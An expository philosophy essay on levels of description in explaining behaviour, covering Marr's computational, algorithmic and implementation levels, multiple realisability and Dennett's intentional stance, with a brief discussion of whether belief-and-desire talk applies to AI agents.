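# Levels of description, the intentional stance and artificial agents

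## One action, several descriptions

A level of description is a vocabulary for describing and explaining what a system does. Most systems have more than one. Suppose a woman sees dark clouds through her window and takes an umbrella. A physiologist could explain this in terms of nerve cells and muscles, and a psychologist in terms of seeing, remembering and inferring. Her neighbour, who knows neither science, would say that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. All three explanations can be right, and philosophers have argued for decades over how such accounts fit together. The argument now extends to computers, because people describe them in all of these ways too.

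The neurobiological description starts with light from the sky, which changes the voltage across receptor cells in her retinas. Activity spreads along the optic nerves and through the thalamus to the visual cortex, and from there into much of the rest of the brain. Later, cells in the motor cortex fire, followed by motor neurons in the spinal cord. These neurons release acetylcholine onto the muscles of her forearm and hand, which makes the muscle fibres contract and her fingers close. With enough detail, a physiologist could in principle predict which muscles will tighten, when, and how hard. Some predictions need this vocabulary. For example, curare blocks acetylcholine at the muscle, so a dose of it will leave her hand limp however much she wants the umbrella.

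But if she had used her other hand, or asked her son to pass the umbrella, quite different neurons and muscles would have been involved, and she would still have got her umbrella for the same reason. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn built an argument on this in 1984, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* retells. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, rushes to a phone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows that 911 is the emergency number can predict the next digit. Yet a person might have learned that number, noticed the crash or moved a finger to the key in any of an unlimited number of physical ways, which may have nothing in common that a physiologist would recognise. Someone who studies only neurons and muscle contractions could explain each call separately and miss the generalisation that covers them all. *Multiple Realizability* goes further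 and says that physiology cannot tell us that another 1 is coming. That seems too strong for a single case, since a complete physical account of one caller would include where the finger goes next. But that account would give the physiologist no reason to expect the same of the next caller.

The psychological description covers the woman's mental processes. She sees the clouds, classes them as low and dark, recalls that similar clouds brought rain last week, infers that rain is likely, and remembers where she left the umbrella. A psychologist with a good model of these steps can predict things that the physiologist and the neighbour are not well placed to predict, such as that she will take longer to decide under an ambiguous sky, or that a phone call at the door may make her forget the umbrella. This description leaves out neurons and, so far, any reason for taking the umbrella, so a woman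 who loved getting wet could go through all the same steps and leave it in the stand.

Her reasons explain the purpose of her action. On the usual account of action, which the philosopher Colin McGinn sets out with this same example in *Belief, Desire, and Action* (and then disputes), the desire to stay dry and the belief that umbrellas keep people dry make someone take an umbrella only in combination. The belief is not enough by itself because, as McGinn remarks, she might feel like a soaking today. Her neighbour can predict a good deal from knowing both. If the forecast changes, she will put the umbrella back. If the stand is empty, she will look for a raincoat or call a taxi, though those movements have almost nothing in common with reaching for a handle. Her neighbour cannot tell from her reasons how she came to believe it would rain, or why she forgot the umbrella on Tuesday, when she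 had the same belief and desire.

Explanations by reasons also stop sooner than one might think. McGinn complains that philosophers have generalised from cases that involve tools. A man who wants to flex his finger simply flexes it, with no belief about the best means of doing so, and the same is true of swallowing or walking. If he is right, the woman has a reason for taking the umbrella but does no further reasoning about closing each finger on the handle, and explaining how she closes them requires terms other than belief and desire.

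### What beliefs and desires are about

Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes because each joins an attitude to a content that a "that" clause can express. The woman believes that it will rain and a farmer hopes that it will, so they have different attitudes to the same content. People routinely use such states to predict what others will do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at the party. We can guess what Jay will do without any science.

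States with content have intentionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines as the power of minds to be about things, or to represent them. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. The word misleads English speakers because it covers far more than intending to do something. A fear, a memory, or a belief about yesterday's weather also has intentionality.

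Unlike a kiss, a thought or feeling can be directed at something that does not exist. A reader can love Anna Karenina, and the woman's belief is about rain even if no rain ever falls. What a person believes also depends on how they think of the thing. In the encyclopedia's example, Ava believes that Hesperus is shining but does not believe that Phosphorus is, because she has not learned that both names refer to the same planet. Similarly, the woman will reach for the object in the stand only if she takes it for an umbrella. If she takes it for a walking stick, she will go out without it and get wet.

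In a weaker sense, the clouds themselves "mean" rain, as smoke means fire. Some philosophers hope to explain the intentionality of minds in terms of such regularities, but Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, reports that they have had great difficulty with error. If the clouds bring no rain, the woman who took an umbrella because of them has made a mistake, though the clouds have not, and a theory of belief has to allow for her mistake.

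She uses her belief and her desire in practical reasoning, which settles what to do, whereas theoretical reasoning settles what to think and ends in a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* explains the difference partly by what a person should change when mind and world don't match. If she finds that the sky is clear, she should give up the belief that it will rain. If she finds that she hasn't yet picked up the umbrella, she has no reason to give up her intention to take it and should go and pick it up. Philosophers disagree about whether practical reasoning ends in the judgement that she ought to take the umbrella, the intention to take it, or the act itself, but they agree that practical reason includes some capacity to change what a person intends.

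### Levels of description and levels of organisation

Levels of description are different from levels of organisation, and picturing the three descriptions as floors of a building, with neurons at the bottom and reasons at the top, confuses the two. *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes levels of organisation as structures in nature that scientists usually identify by part and whole. Atoms make up molecules, molecules make up cells, and so on up to organisms and ecosystems. Even these levels don't always stack neatly. For example, blood counts as a tissue, but it contains water and vitamins directly, without cells in between.

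In *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, Johnson (2009) contrasts two sets of things. Atoms, molecules and a cell are different physical things, the larger composed of the smaller. A stretch of DNA, a gene and a carrier of hereditary information are one physical thing described in three ways, so the gene is not a part of the carrier. Johnson argues that psychological capacities relate to the activity of neurons in the way the gene relates to the DNA. On that view, the woman's memory of last week's rain is some of the activity of her neurons described in another vocabulary, rather than a large object with neurons as its parts.

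List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, defines a level of description precisely. A level divides the set of all the ways the morning could have gone, in full detail, into classes of possibilities that its concepts cannot distinguish. (Formally, the level is an equivalence relation on the set.) One level is higher than another when its division is strictly coarser, meaning that it merges some of the other's classes and splits none. A morning on which one extra cell fires in the woman's visual cortex and a morning on which it stays silent are two possibilities for the physiologist and a single one for her neighbour. Levels need not form a single ranking. Biology and geology may both be higher than physics without either being higher than the other.

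Reasons may not be higher than neurons in this exact sense. If what a belief is about depends partly on things outside the head, two women could match neuron for neuron and still believe different things. The neighbour would then be drawing a distinction that a physiologist who looked only at the brain could not, and the finer description would have to include the women's surroundings as well.

List's definition leaves open whether a level of description matches anything in the world. In *Matter, Levels, and Consciousness*, Hobbs (1990) gives an example of one that did not. He suggests that botanists may once have found it useful to explain what plants do on the model of intentional action. The biochemistry then turned out to be simple enough that they didn't need the extra level, and they dropped it. Hobbs contrasts this with molecules, cells and nations, which scientists take to exist because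 the theories that mention them succeed. He calls these levels of organisation too, but he uses the phrase more loosely than biologists do, because his concern is whether something in nature corresponds to the description.

The philosopher John Searle, whom Hobbs was answering, holds that a level of description is only a manner of speaking unless something at that level has causal effects. His example in *The Explanation of Cognition* (1997) is a visitor to Britain who drives on the left because she is following the rule "Drive on the left". Searle counts this as a genuine causal explanation, although it cites no neurons, because the rule she is following helps to produce her driving.

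### The same pattern in different materials

The neighbour's description ignores so much about neurons that perhaps it could be true of something that has none. This idea underlies multiple realisability, the thesis that physical states of quite different kinds can realise the same mental state. Hilary Putnam introduced it into the philosophy of mind in 1967, against philosophers who held that each kind of mental state is identical with a kind of brain state. Mammals, birds and reptiles all seem to feel pain, and perhaps octopuses do too, but their nervous systems differ so much that they seem unlikely to share a single physical state that is present exactly when they are in pain. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, uses memory as the example. Humans remember with the hippocampus and bees with structures called mushroom bodies, and an implanted silicon chip might one day do the same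 job.

Computers entered the argument early because software is the textbook example of a pattern that does not depend on its material. Polger points out that no single physical process occurs in every possible machine that runs a "copy" command. Many philosophers concluded that a state is a pain or a belief because of its role, meaning what causes it, what other states it leads to and what behaviour it produces. This view, called functionalism, treats pain much as everyone treats mousetraps, which can be made of any material as long as they catch mice, so it gives no reason to rule out in advance that a silicon machine could have beliefs.

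Jerry Fodor took the point further in 1974. Translating psychology into physics would require, for each psychological term, a physical term that picks out the same cases. For "believes that it will rain", the closest physical equivalent would be an enormous list of alternatives, such as a state of human neurons, a state of octopus neurons or a state of circuits. Fodor thought it overwhelmingly unlikely that such a list would appear in any law of physics.

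David Lewis objected to the thesis on the grounds that identities of this sort are always relative to a domain, as winning lottery numbers are relative to a week. Pain may therefore be one physical state in people and another in molluscs, without contradiction. Reductionists after him pointed to temperature, which is one thing in a gas and another in a solid, yet which physicists regard as a model of successful reduction. More recent critics doubt the examples themselves. In one, experimenters redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could apparently see. Polger reports the sceptics' answer that these animals saw much worse than ordinary ferrets, so the capacity was not quite the same. The sceptics add that the ferrets' auditory cortex had grown some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex, so it was not quite a different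 material.

Lewis's reply is compatible with the idea of a machine with beliefs. It implies only that belief in a machine would be a different physical state from belief in a person. The ferret case is more of a problem for anyone who argues from multiple realisability to thinking computers. It suggests that we have to establish case by case whether a different material has the same state, and that performance that looks similar at first glance is not enough to establish this.

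### Where authors draw the lines

Not everyone divides the woman's action into three levels. List defines the psychological level by beliefs, desires and "other mental states and processes", which puts her inferring and her wanting on the same level. Johnson has one level for what a capacity is, another for the procedure that carries it out and a third for the biology, but none for reasons. Searle explains cognition by what the agent is trying to do until he reaches things she "just does", which he explains by neurobiology, with no level in between. According to Hobbs, cognitive scientists hope to put two levels between intentions and neurobiology, one of symbols and rules and a lower one of simple connected units that behave somewhat like neurons. The two best-known schemes, David Marr's levels of analysis and Daniel Dennett's stances, have three tiers each, but writers dispute whether the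 tiers match.

Keeping the psychological and the intentional apart is useful when the subject is a machine, because an engineer may know every step by which a program arrives at its output, but that may not settle whether the program wants anything.

### Machines that take umbrellas

A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its developers train it to predict text and usually train it further to hold conversations and carry out tasks. An AI agent is a program that works towards a task by taking actions over many steps. Today, such programs are usually built on a language model. An agent may search the web, run code or place an order, and it uses the result of each step to help choose the next.

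Suppose a traveller tells such an agent to order what she needs for a week in Bergen. The agent retrieves the forecast and includes an umbrella in the order. An engineer could describe this as voltages in chips. A researcher might describe how the program extracted the word "rain" from a web page and how that word affected the choice of items. The traveller will most likely say that the agent ordered an umbrella because it expected rain and was trying to keep her dry. This description lets her make decent predictions, for instance that a sunny forecast would have produced a different order.

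Her description may be true of the agent, as the neighbour's is true of the woman. Or it may be a convenience that people will drop once they understand the mechanism well enough, like the botanists' talk of what plants were trying to do. Much of the philosophical literature on machine minds is about which of these is correct, and whether the two differ sharply at all.

The woman has a stake in staying dry. She weighs her reasons as her own, and she can judge that she ought to take the umbrella and then be too lazy to take it. Even if the description is true of a machine, and it really has states that represent the weather and steer its actions towards a goal, it might have nothing that corresponds to this part of human practical reasoning.

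## Marr's three levels of analysis

David Marr was a British neuroscientist who joined the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT in the 1970s, after growing dissatisfied with explaining the brain by its cells. In 1969 he had published a theory of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. He took it to be a large and simple memory in which each of 15 million cells can learn more than 200 patterns. But Marr (1982) admitted in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision*, that the theory did not help anyone program a mechanical arm, even if it was correct. An engineer would learn from it that a versatile arm needs a big memory at some point, but not why, or what to store in it.

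Marr thought that research on vision had the same gap. Physiologists had found cells in the brain that respond to lines, and others that respond to hands. If they also found a cell that fires only when a person sees her grandmother, they would know that the cell exists, but not how to build one out of the cells that send it signals. Marr compared this to studying bird flight by looking only at feathers. The shape of a feather makes sense to someone who knows aerodynamics, and he wanted an equivalent theory for vision.

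Marr's scheme came out of long discussions with the physicist Tomaso Poggio in the spring of 1976. They started from Poggio's work with Werner Reichardt on the visual system of the fly, which distinguished the levels of cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the whole animal. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalls that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. While a record of behaviour describes what the fly does when a surface looms in front of it, a computational analysis identifies the problem the fly has to solve, which other animals and machines may have to solve too.

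Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, distinguish four levels: the computation, the algorithm that carries it out, the mechanisms that the algorithm uses, and the hardware. Marr (1976), in the working paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, gives transistors and neurons as examples of hardware, and adders, multipliers and memories as examples of mechanisms. The paper illustrates the levels with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. Mathematicians can define the transform without saying how to calculate it. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will calculate it with a serial algorithm, while one with a laser and photographic plates will use a parallel optical method. The problem determines the computation, and the choice of algorithm depends on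 both the problem and the available mechanisms.

By the time he wrote *Vision*, Marr had merged mechanisms and hardware into a single level. He wrote that one needs to understand a device at several levels, and that it is "perhaps most useful" to think in terms of three.

### What, why and how

The computational level covers what a system computes and why. The "what" is a mapping from inputs to outputs, stated precisely enough to do mathematics with, and the "why" is an argument that this mapping, rather than another, suits the task. The name can be misleading, because "computation" suggests a series of steps, which Marr put at the algorithmic level. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and what procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Searle denies that the physics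 of a device can settle which algorithm it is running.

Marr defined a representation as a formal system that makes certain information explicit, together with rules for applying it. For example, the number thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals show at a glance whether a number is a power of ten but not whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. Multiplication is also difficult in Roman numerals. The choice of representation therefore affects which procedures are easy.

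Marr's main illustration was a supermarket cash register. It computes addition, which takes a pair of numbers such as 3 and 4 to the single number 7, however they are written. To explain why it adds, Marr looked at what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing and should not change the price of the other goods. The order of the goods should not matter. Splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately should not change the total. Someone who buys an item and returns it should have spent nothing overall. Multiplication does not meet these expectations, since a free item would reduce the whole bill to zero.

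Marr added that it is a mathematical theorem that these conditions define addition. Whether this is true depends on how one reads the condition about piles. Marr equated it with the associative law, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), and in that form the four conditions also allow other operations. A shop would satisfy all four if it cubed the prices, added the cubes and charged the cube root of the result. Items at £3 and £4 would then cost about £4.50 together. A shopper would object that the two items cost £7 if she paid for them separately, but her objection relies on the fact that the coins she hands over in two payments add up. So the register adds partly because amounts of money add, which is a fact about the world outside the register.

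At the algorithmic level, most cash registers use Arabic numerals and carrying. To add £2.75 and £1.50, the machine adds the digits from right to left, carrying 1 when 7 and 5 make 12, and gets £4.25. A register that worked in binary would follow different steps but print the same bill. At the implementation level, McClamrock (1991) suggests in *Marr's Three Levels* that a digit could be the position of a ten-notch metal wheel or a set of electrical states in a circuit. A child doing the sum on paper may use the same algorithm as the register with none of the same parts. Marr also mentions a machine that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, to play noughts and crosses by a method that cannot lose.

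Marr described the three levels as coupled, "but only loosely", so some phenomena may be explained at only one or two of them. For example, the physical workings of the eye mainly explain the afterimage we see after staring at a light bulb. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two positions. Presumably some network in the brain has two stable states, but few people would accept an explanation that left out the two solid shapes that the drawing fits equally well. Errors can help researchers identify the algorithm, because different algorithms fail in different ways. Marr and Poggio replaced their first algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, mainly because of experiments on human perception, but they kept the computational theory.

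Marr also used the levels to answer people who say that the brain cannot be like a computer because brains work in parallel and computers work serially. He replied that this is a difference between algorithms, and that a programmer can rewrite any parallel program as a serial one, so the difference gives no reason to think that a computer could not do the same task. His reply is sound if the task consists in computing some function, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that thinking or wanting consists in that.

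### Two cases from the brain

An image reaches the retina as a pattern of brightness, and one of the first tasks is to find where objects begin and end. In a row of six points with brightness 10, 10, 20, 40, 50 and 50, the differences between neighbours are 0, 10, 20, 10 and 0, and the differences between those are 10, 10, −10 and −10. This last series changes sign where the brightness climbs fastest, between the 20 and the 40. In calculus terms, the second derivative crosses zero where the first derivative peaks.

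For a whole image, Marr wrote the operation as ∇²G ∗ I. Here I is the brightness at each point, and G is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped blur that removes fine detail. The symbol ∇² adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions, and the star stands for convolution, applying the combined filter at every point of the image. Changing the width of the blur picks out edges at different scales. Marr believed that the retina performs roughly this operation. At the end of *Vision* he compared the formula with a piece of retina and a silicon chip built to perform the same operation, and called the three similar at the most general level of description.

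Nothing in the formula refers to objects, though, and Marr held that we should not call the zero-crossings "edges" without saying why. The justification is that, in our surroundings, reflected light tends to change sharply at the boundaries of objects. A shadow on a pavement has a sharp edge too, but the pattern holds often enough to be useful. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that this fact about the world explains why the visual system takes derivatives rather than, say, factorising numbers.

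They add a case in which the fit between brain and world is more exact. Signals for moving the eyes reach the brainstem as velocities, whether the eyes are jumping to a new target, following a moving one or compensating for a turn of the head. To bring the eye to the right position, the brain also needs a signal for position. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, a network in two small regions of the brainstem appears to produce it for horizontal movements. This network, the neural integrator, sums velocity over time:

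E(t) = E(0) + ∫₀ᵗ v(s) ds

where E is the position of the eye and v its velocity. If the eye turns at 20 degrees per second for half a second, it ends up 10 degrees from where it began. The same equation holds of the eyeball itself, whatever the brain does, because that is how position and velocity are related. A network that integrates will therefore keep in step with the eye, and one that multiplied its inputs would send the eye to the wrong place.

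The relation helped researchers discover the function as well as explain it. Recordings had shown that the network received velocity signals and produced position signals, and theorists quickly inferred that it integrates. But Bechtel and Shagrir think Marr was too optimistic about this method. The relevant fact about the environment is often far from obvious, and researchers have to find it by experiment.

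### What belongs at the top level

Marr died in 1980, before *Vision* was published, and left no systematic account of the computational level. Philosophers have since interpreted this level in very different ways. Shagrir and Bechtel (2014) describe and criticise these interpretations in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*.

On the most common reading, Marr's computational level describes a task by what its inputs and outputs represent. For example, early vision takes representations of light and produces representations of edges. On this reading, real explanation begins only with the algorithm. Dennett reads Marr this way and thinks "computational" is a misleading name for the level. Shagrir and Bechtel reply that this reading would make the level nearly trivial, because physiologists knew that cells in the visual cortex respond to oriented lines long before Marr offered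 a computational theory of them.

Others take the top level to describe an idealised competence. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's knowledge of her language from her performance, with its slips and unfinished sentences. Marr compared his top level to Chomsky's theory of grammar. Such an idealisation has to stay fairly close to the facts. McClamrock points out that we can treat a machine as an adder if it goes wrong only on astronomically large sums, but probably not if it goes wrong on everything above 7.

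The philosopher Frances Egan holds that the computational level consists of mathematics alone. On her view, the theory of the retina is that it computes ∇²G ∗ I, and this theory does not depend on the numbers standing for light. The same filter applied to a map of rainfall would perform the same computation. Egan calls talk of edges a "gloss" that connects the mathematics with the ability we wanted to explain.

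Shagrir and Bechtel accept this as an account of Marr's "what" but object that it leaves out his "why". Their main example is the matching of images from the two eyes. If each eye sees four dots, there are 16 possible pairings of a left dot with a right one, and only four are correct. Marr and Poggio proposed that the brain finds these by computing a matching in which each dot has at most one partner and the offset between partners, which depends on distance from the viewer, varies smoothly almost everywhere. These two conditions correspond to the facts that a point on a surface is in only one place at a time and that most surfaces are fairly smooth. In a world where every object was covered in spikes, the same brain could compute the same function, if a matching that met both conditions existed, but there would be no reason to expect the pairs to be correct. The algorithm and the neurons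 would be the same in both worlds, so neither can explain why the function finds the correct pairs in ours.

Marr's text favours Egan's critics, since he called the question of why the cash register adds "the other half" of this level of explanation. But their disagreement with Egan is narrower than it looks. They concede that what the retinal cells represent may be a gloss, and they put physical facts about surfaces and light back into the theory. If that is right, someone could give a complete computational account of a machine without deciding whether its states are about anything. Newell and Pylyshyn would then each have had a reason to put a separate level of knowledge or meaning above the algorithm.

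### What Bayesians take from Marr

Many cognitive scientists who cite Marr today are Bayesians, meaning that they model people as reasoners who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Take the woman with the umbrella. Suppose that it rains on 30 per cent of mornings where she lives, and that low dark clouds appear on 80 per cent of rainy mornings and 20 per cent of dry ones. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of rain given such clouds is

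(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

A Bayesian model of the woman specifies how confident she ought to be but leaves open how she arrives at that confidence. Bayesians justify this by appealing to Marr's computational level, and they recommend his order of work, from the function to the algorithm to the neurons. They give the example of a pocket calculator with unfamiliar symbols on its keys. We are much more likely to work out its procedure once we realise that it adds.

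Bechtel and Shagrir argue that Marr and the Bayesians share a vocabulary but describe different things. Marr wanted to describe, in idealised form, the function that the visual system actually computes. Bayesians describe the function that a system should compute and assume that the actual one is close to it. Suppose the woman says that she is 90 per cent sure of rain. If the theory was meant to describe the function she computes, it is wrong. A Bayesian can say instead that she approximates the right answer badly, or that she started from different assumptions about the weather.

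Critics have objected to this latitude. *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, published in 2025, accuses proponents of switching between Marr's levels whenever evidence challenges their claims at one of them, and calls the appeal to his framework a "rhetorical escape hatch". According to the paper, they often only sketch the algorithm or leave it out. In *Thirty years after Marr's vision*, Peebles and Cooper also worry that the algorithmic level is neglected, both by Bayesians working at the level above and by reductionist neuroscientists working at the level below. The complaint applies to anyone who says that the brain performs Bayesian inference, because that is a claim about a procedure and needs evidence about the procedure. It doesn't apply to someone who claims only to have found the right answer to a problem that people face.

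### Objections to the scheme

McClamrock objects to fixing the number of levels at three. A computer that keeps a shop's accounts may be running a program written in Lisp. Another program translates it into machine instructions, which logic gates carry out. Each of these layers has its own parts and procedures and implements the one above, so "implementation" need not be physical. Research should determine how many such layers a brain has, and a framework should not fix the number in advance.

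McClamrock also thinks that Marr treated two changes of viewpoint as one: a change of grain, from large components to the smaller ones inside them, and a change of context, from what a part is like in itself to what it does in the larger system. An air valve in a carburettor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them, though its size is the same in both places. He proposes treating Marr's levels as kinds of question to ask about any layer: what its structure is, what its parts contribute to the whole, and how its basic operations are carried out.

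Marr could have accepted most of this, since he had already moved from four levels to three for convenience, and Bechtel and Shagrir likewise treat his levels as types of analysis rather than layers of the brain. But the mistake McClamrock describes has caused practical problems. In 1985 the psychologist Donald Broadbent argued that the neural network models of James McClelland and David Rumelhart described only implementation, below the algorithmic level where ordinary psychology worked. McClelland and Rumelhart replied that their models were the algorithmic ones. If there can be several algorithmic layers, each side may have been describing one of them.

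Other critics say that Marr made the levels too independent. In the closing pages of *Vision* he asks whether they are independent and answers "Not really", though he adds that the computational theory is rather independent of the other two. He knew that hardware affects the choice of algorithm. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas a conventional computer of his time had about as many connections as gates, so parallel methods that suit a brain may be impractical on a chip. Some neuroscientists and philosophers go much further than these critics and hold that an account of the neurons is all the explanation we need.

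Bechtel and Shagrir answer them with a circuit in which each of two elements inhibits the other. Over a wide range of strengths, such a circuit acts as a switch that takes a strong input to turn on and stays on until the input falls well below that strength. Biologists have repeatedly found this circuit in gene-regulating networks. Its behaviour depends on how the elements are arranged, not on what they are made of, so a list of the molecules in one cell would not reveal why the same behaviour turns up elsewhere. Bechtel and Shagrir agree that the parts still matter, since a given set of components may be unable to run a given algorithm. Poggio, too, now wants to emphasise the connections between levels. Neuroscientists still disagree about how useful the scheme is to them. In a 2024 debate in the *Journal of Physiology*, *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework* (Pillow,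 2024) opposed Lengyel's *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*.

A more radical criticism is that the levels come from engineering and may not fit brains at all. In *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, Chirimuuta (2022) notes that Marr defines all three using machines and only then turns to the nervous system, without commenting on the change. Dennett had already remarked that the levels match the stages of an engineering project, in which engineers describe the ability they want, work out a design and then build it. Engineers also separate the parts of a computer that process information from those that only hold the machine together or keep it running. Brains evolved, so they need not be divided this way. For example, biologists long thought that the brain's many glial cells only supported neurons, but these cells now appear to contribute to cognition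 too.

Herbert Simon argued that evolved things should have neat levels. He compared two watchmakers and concluded that the one who puts together stable sub-assemblies is far more likely to finish a watch. He reasoned that evolution must also have built complex organisms from relatively independent parts. Chirimuuta replies that evolution reuses existing parts for new purposes, so that components end up influencing each other in every direction. Dennett advises assuming good design as a first approximation and then looking for departures from it, but this helps only if the approximation is close enough. Chirimuuta concludes that scientists may be unable to do without the simplification, but that they should stop treating its usefulness as evidence that the brain is a computer.

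The neural integrator shows that the simplification can succeed in a brain, at least for a small circuit with one clear job. It is much less certain that the woman's whole process of deciding to take her umbrella divides up so cleanly. Chirimuuta's objection does not apply to a cash register, because people designed it in roughly those stages. But it does apply to large neural networks, whose organisation develops during training and which lack the transparency that made machines a helpful comparison.

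### Learning and evolution

Poggio's 2012 revision, which addresses systems of this kind, kept computation, algorithms and hardware and added learning and development above them, with evolution at the top. Marr had asked what a visual system computes. Poggio thought it at least as important to ask how a child comes to compute it and how the species evolved the ability to learn it. He pointed out that engineers who can make a machine learn to recognise objects can reproduce the ability without understanding which algorithm the machine ends up with.

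Poggio gave an example of what an explanation in terms of learning could add. He estimated that a single object can produce about 100 million distinguishable images as its position, angle and size vary, whereas people can distinguish perhaps a hundred to a thousand types of dog. Most of the difficulty in learning to recognise things therefore comes from changes of viewpoint. A learner that first acquires a way of discounting those changes will need far fewer labelled examples afterwards. Poggio conjectured that this is why the visual cortex has a hierarchy of stages. If he is right, the cortex has this structure partly because of what it had to learn from, and a description of adult vision alone would omit that reason.

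Two colleagues objected, and Poggio printed their remarks with the paper. Keith Nishihara suggested that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, and so is another process to analyse alongside vision rather than a level above it. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution isn't just another learning algorithm, and doubted that anyone could describe a system completely "on the learning level" as one can on Marr's. They seem to be right about the classification, because Marr's levels describe what a network does now rather than the history of how it came to do it. Poggio had already conceded that other arrangements might be more logical, and his point about machines does not depend on his list of levels.

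He made it while dismissing deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as probably "just a distraction". Such networks soon came to dominate computer vision and now underlie nearly all of AI. They bear out his remark that engineers can build an ability without understanding it. The designer of a cash register decides that it will add, chooses the procedure and then selects the parts. The developers of a trained network choose its architecture, its data and a measure of success, and training sets the values that determine what it computes. They know the hardware in full and can inspect every one of those values, but they have to investigate the network, much as Marr investigated the retina, to find out which function it computes and by what steps. The design no longer sets the boundaries between levels, and *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* (Angelou, 2025) finds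 that researchers studying language models have to argue for where they draw them.

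## The intentional stance, and whether successful prediction is enough for belief

Someone playing chess against a computer can often guess its next move by asking what a good player would do in its position, without knowing anything about its algorithm or circuits. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief on guesses of this kind. Whereas Marr wanted to explain how an information processor works, Dennett began with an observer who wants to predict what something will do next. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) he distinguished three ways of predicting behaviour, which he called stances, and in *True Believers* (1981) he used them to say what it is to have a belief.

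An observer who takes the physical stance predicts a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when she expects a pan left on the heat to burn. In principle the method works for a chess computer too, but nobody could trace the currents through all its circuits in time to make a move. An observer who takes the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will do what its designer meant it to do. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, whether it contains springs or chips. They will be wrong if the clock is broken, and predicting what a clock full of liquid helium will do requires the physical stance.

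An observer who takes the intentional stance assumes that the system is rational. In Dennett's example, you predict that a chess computer will not take your knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook, which it does not want. You can predict this without knowing how the program represents a rook. But assuming rationality also adds a way to be wrong, because a program that runs exactly as designed may still play badly.

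### Working out what an agent will do

To take the intentional stance, an observer first decides to treat a thing as a rational agent. She works out which beliefs, and then which desires, it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, she predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. The observer does what Dennett calls "a little practical reasoning" to make this prediction, but the procedure doesn't require the agent to do any reasoning.

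The basic rule is to attribute the beliefs the agent ought to have. In practice, these are the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. The woman with the umbrella has looked out of her window, so her neighbour can assume that she knows about the clouds, but need not assume that she knows how many panes the window has, though she could easily have counted them. People also have false beliefs, but Dennett thinks each of these needs a special explanation, which will consist mainly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on a bar stool may believe, correctly, that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake on it.

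The observer attributes desires by a similar rule, starting with a short list that includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adding a desire for anything the agent believes to be good for it or to be the best means to something else it wants. Language allows much more specific desires, such as the desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of white Burgundy, which nobody could attribute to a creature without language. Words can also make a desire seem more exact than it was. A diner who asks for baked beans, for example, does not expect the waiter to ask how many. Dennett warns that if we overlook this effect, we may come to think of beliefs and desires as sentences stored in the head.

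The observer starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and revises the assumption downward when she has to. A perfectly rational agent would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and would never believe a contradiction. The observer can manage so many beliefs because she only has to consider the consequences that matter to what the agent is about to do.

Predictions made in this way are often vague. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are reasonable, so the observer can narrow the choice but often can't name the move. But she can also predict events that would be far too hard to predict in practice using physics. Suppose the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB. As Dennett points out, we could predict that the President would confer with the Cabinet and relieve him of his duties, that journalists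 would write about it, and that readers would write to the newspapers in response.

### From lecterns to people

Dennett defines an intentional system as anything for which an observer can use this strategy to predict many things about its behaviour reliably. He holds that being an intentional system is all there is to being a believer. To believe that it will rain, for example, is to be an intentional system for which the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour includes that belief.

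People meet this criterion easily, but the strategy also has some success with fish, spiders and clams. It even works with apple trees. A gardener in a region with late spring storms can use it to choose varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. Dennett therefore had to show that his criterion excludes something. His test case was the lectern he was speaking from. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would keep still, as the lectern does.

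Dennett replies that applying the strategy to the lectern gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. We knew that the lectern would stay put and made up a belief and a desire to fit. The prediction is reliable, but it is the only one we get, and we would make the same prediction if we said that the lectern believed it was at the edge of civilisation and wanted to stay there.

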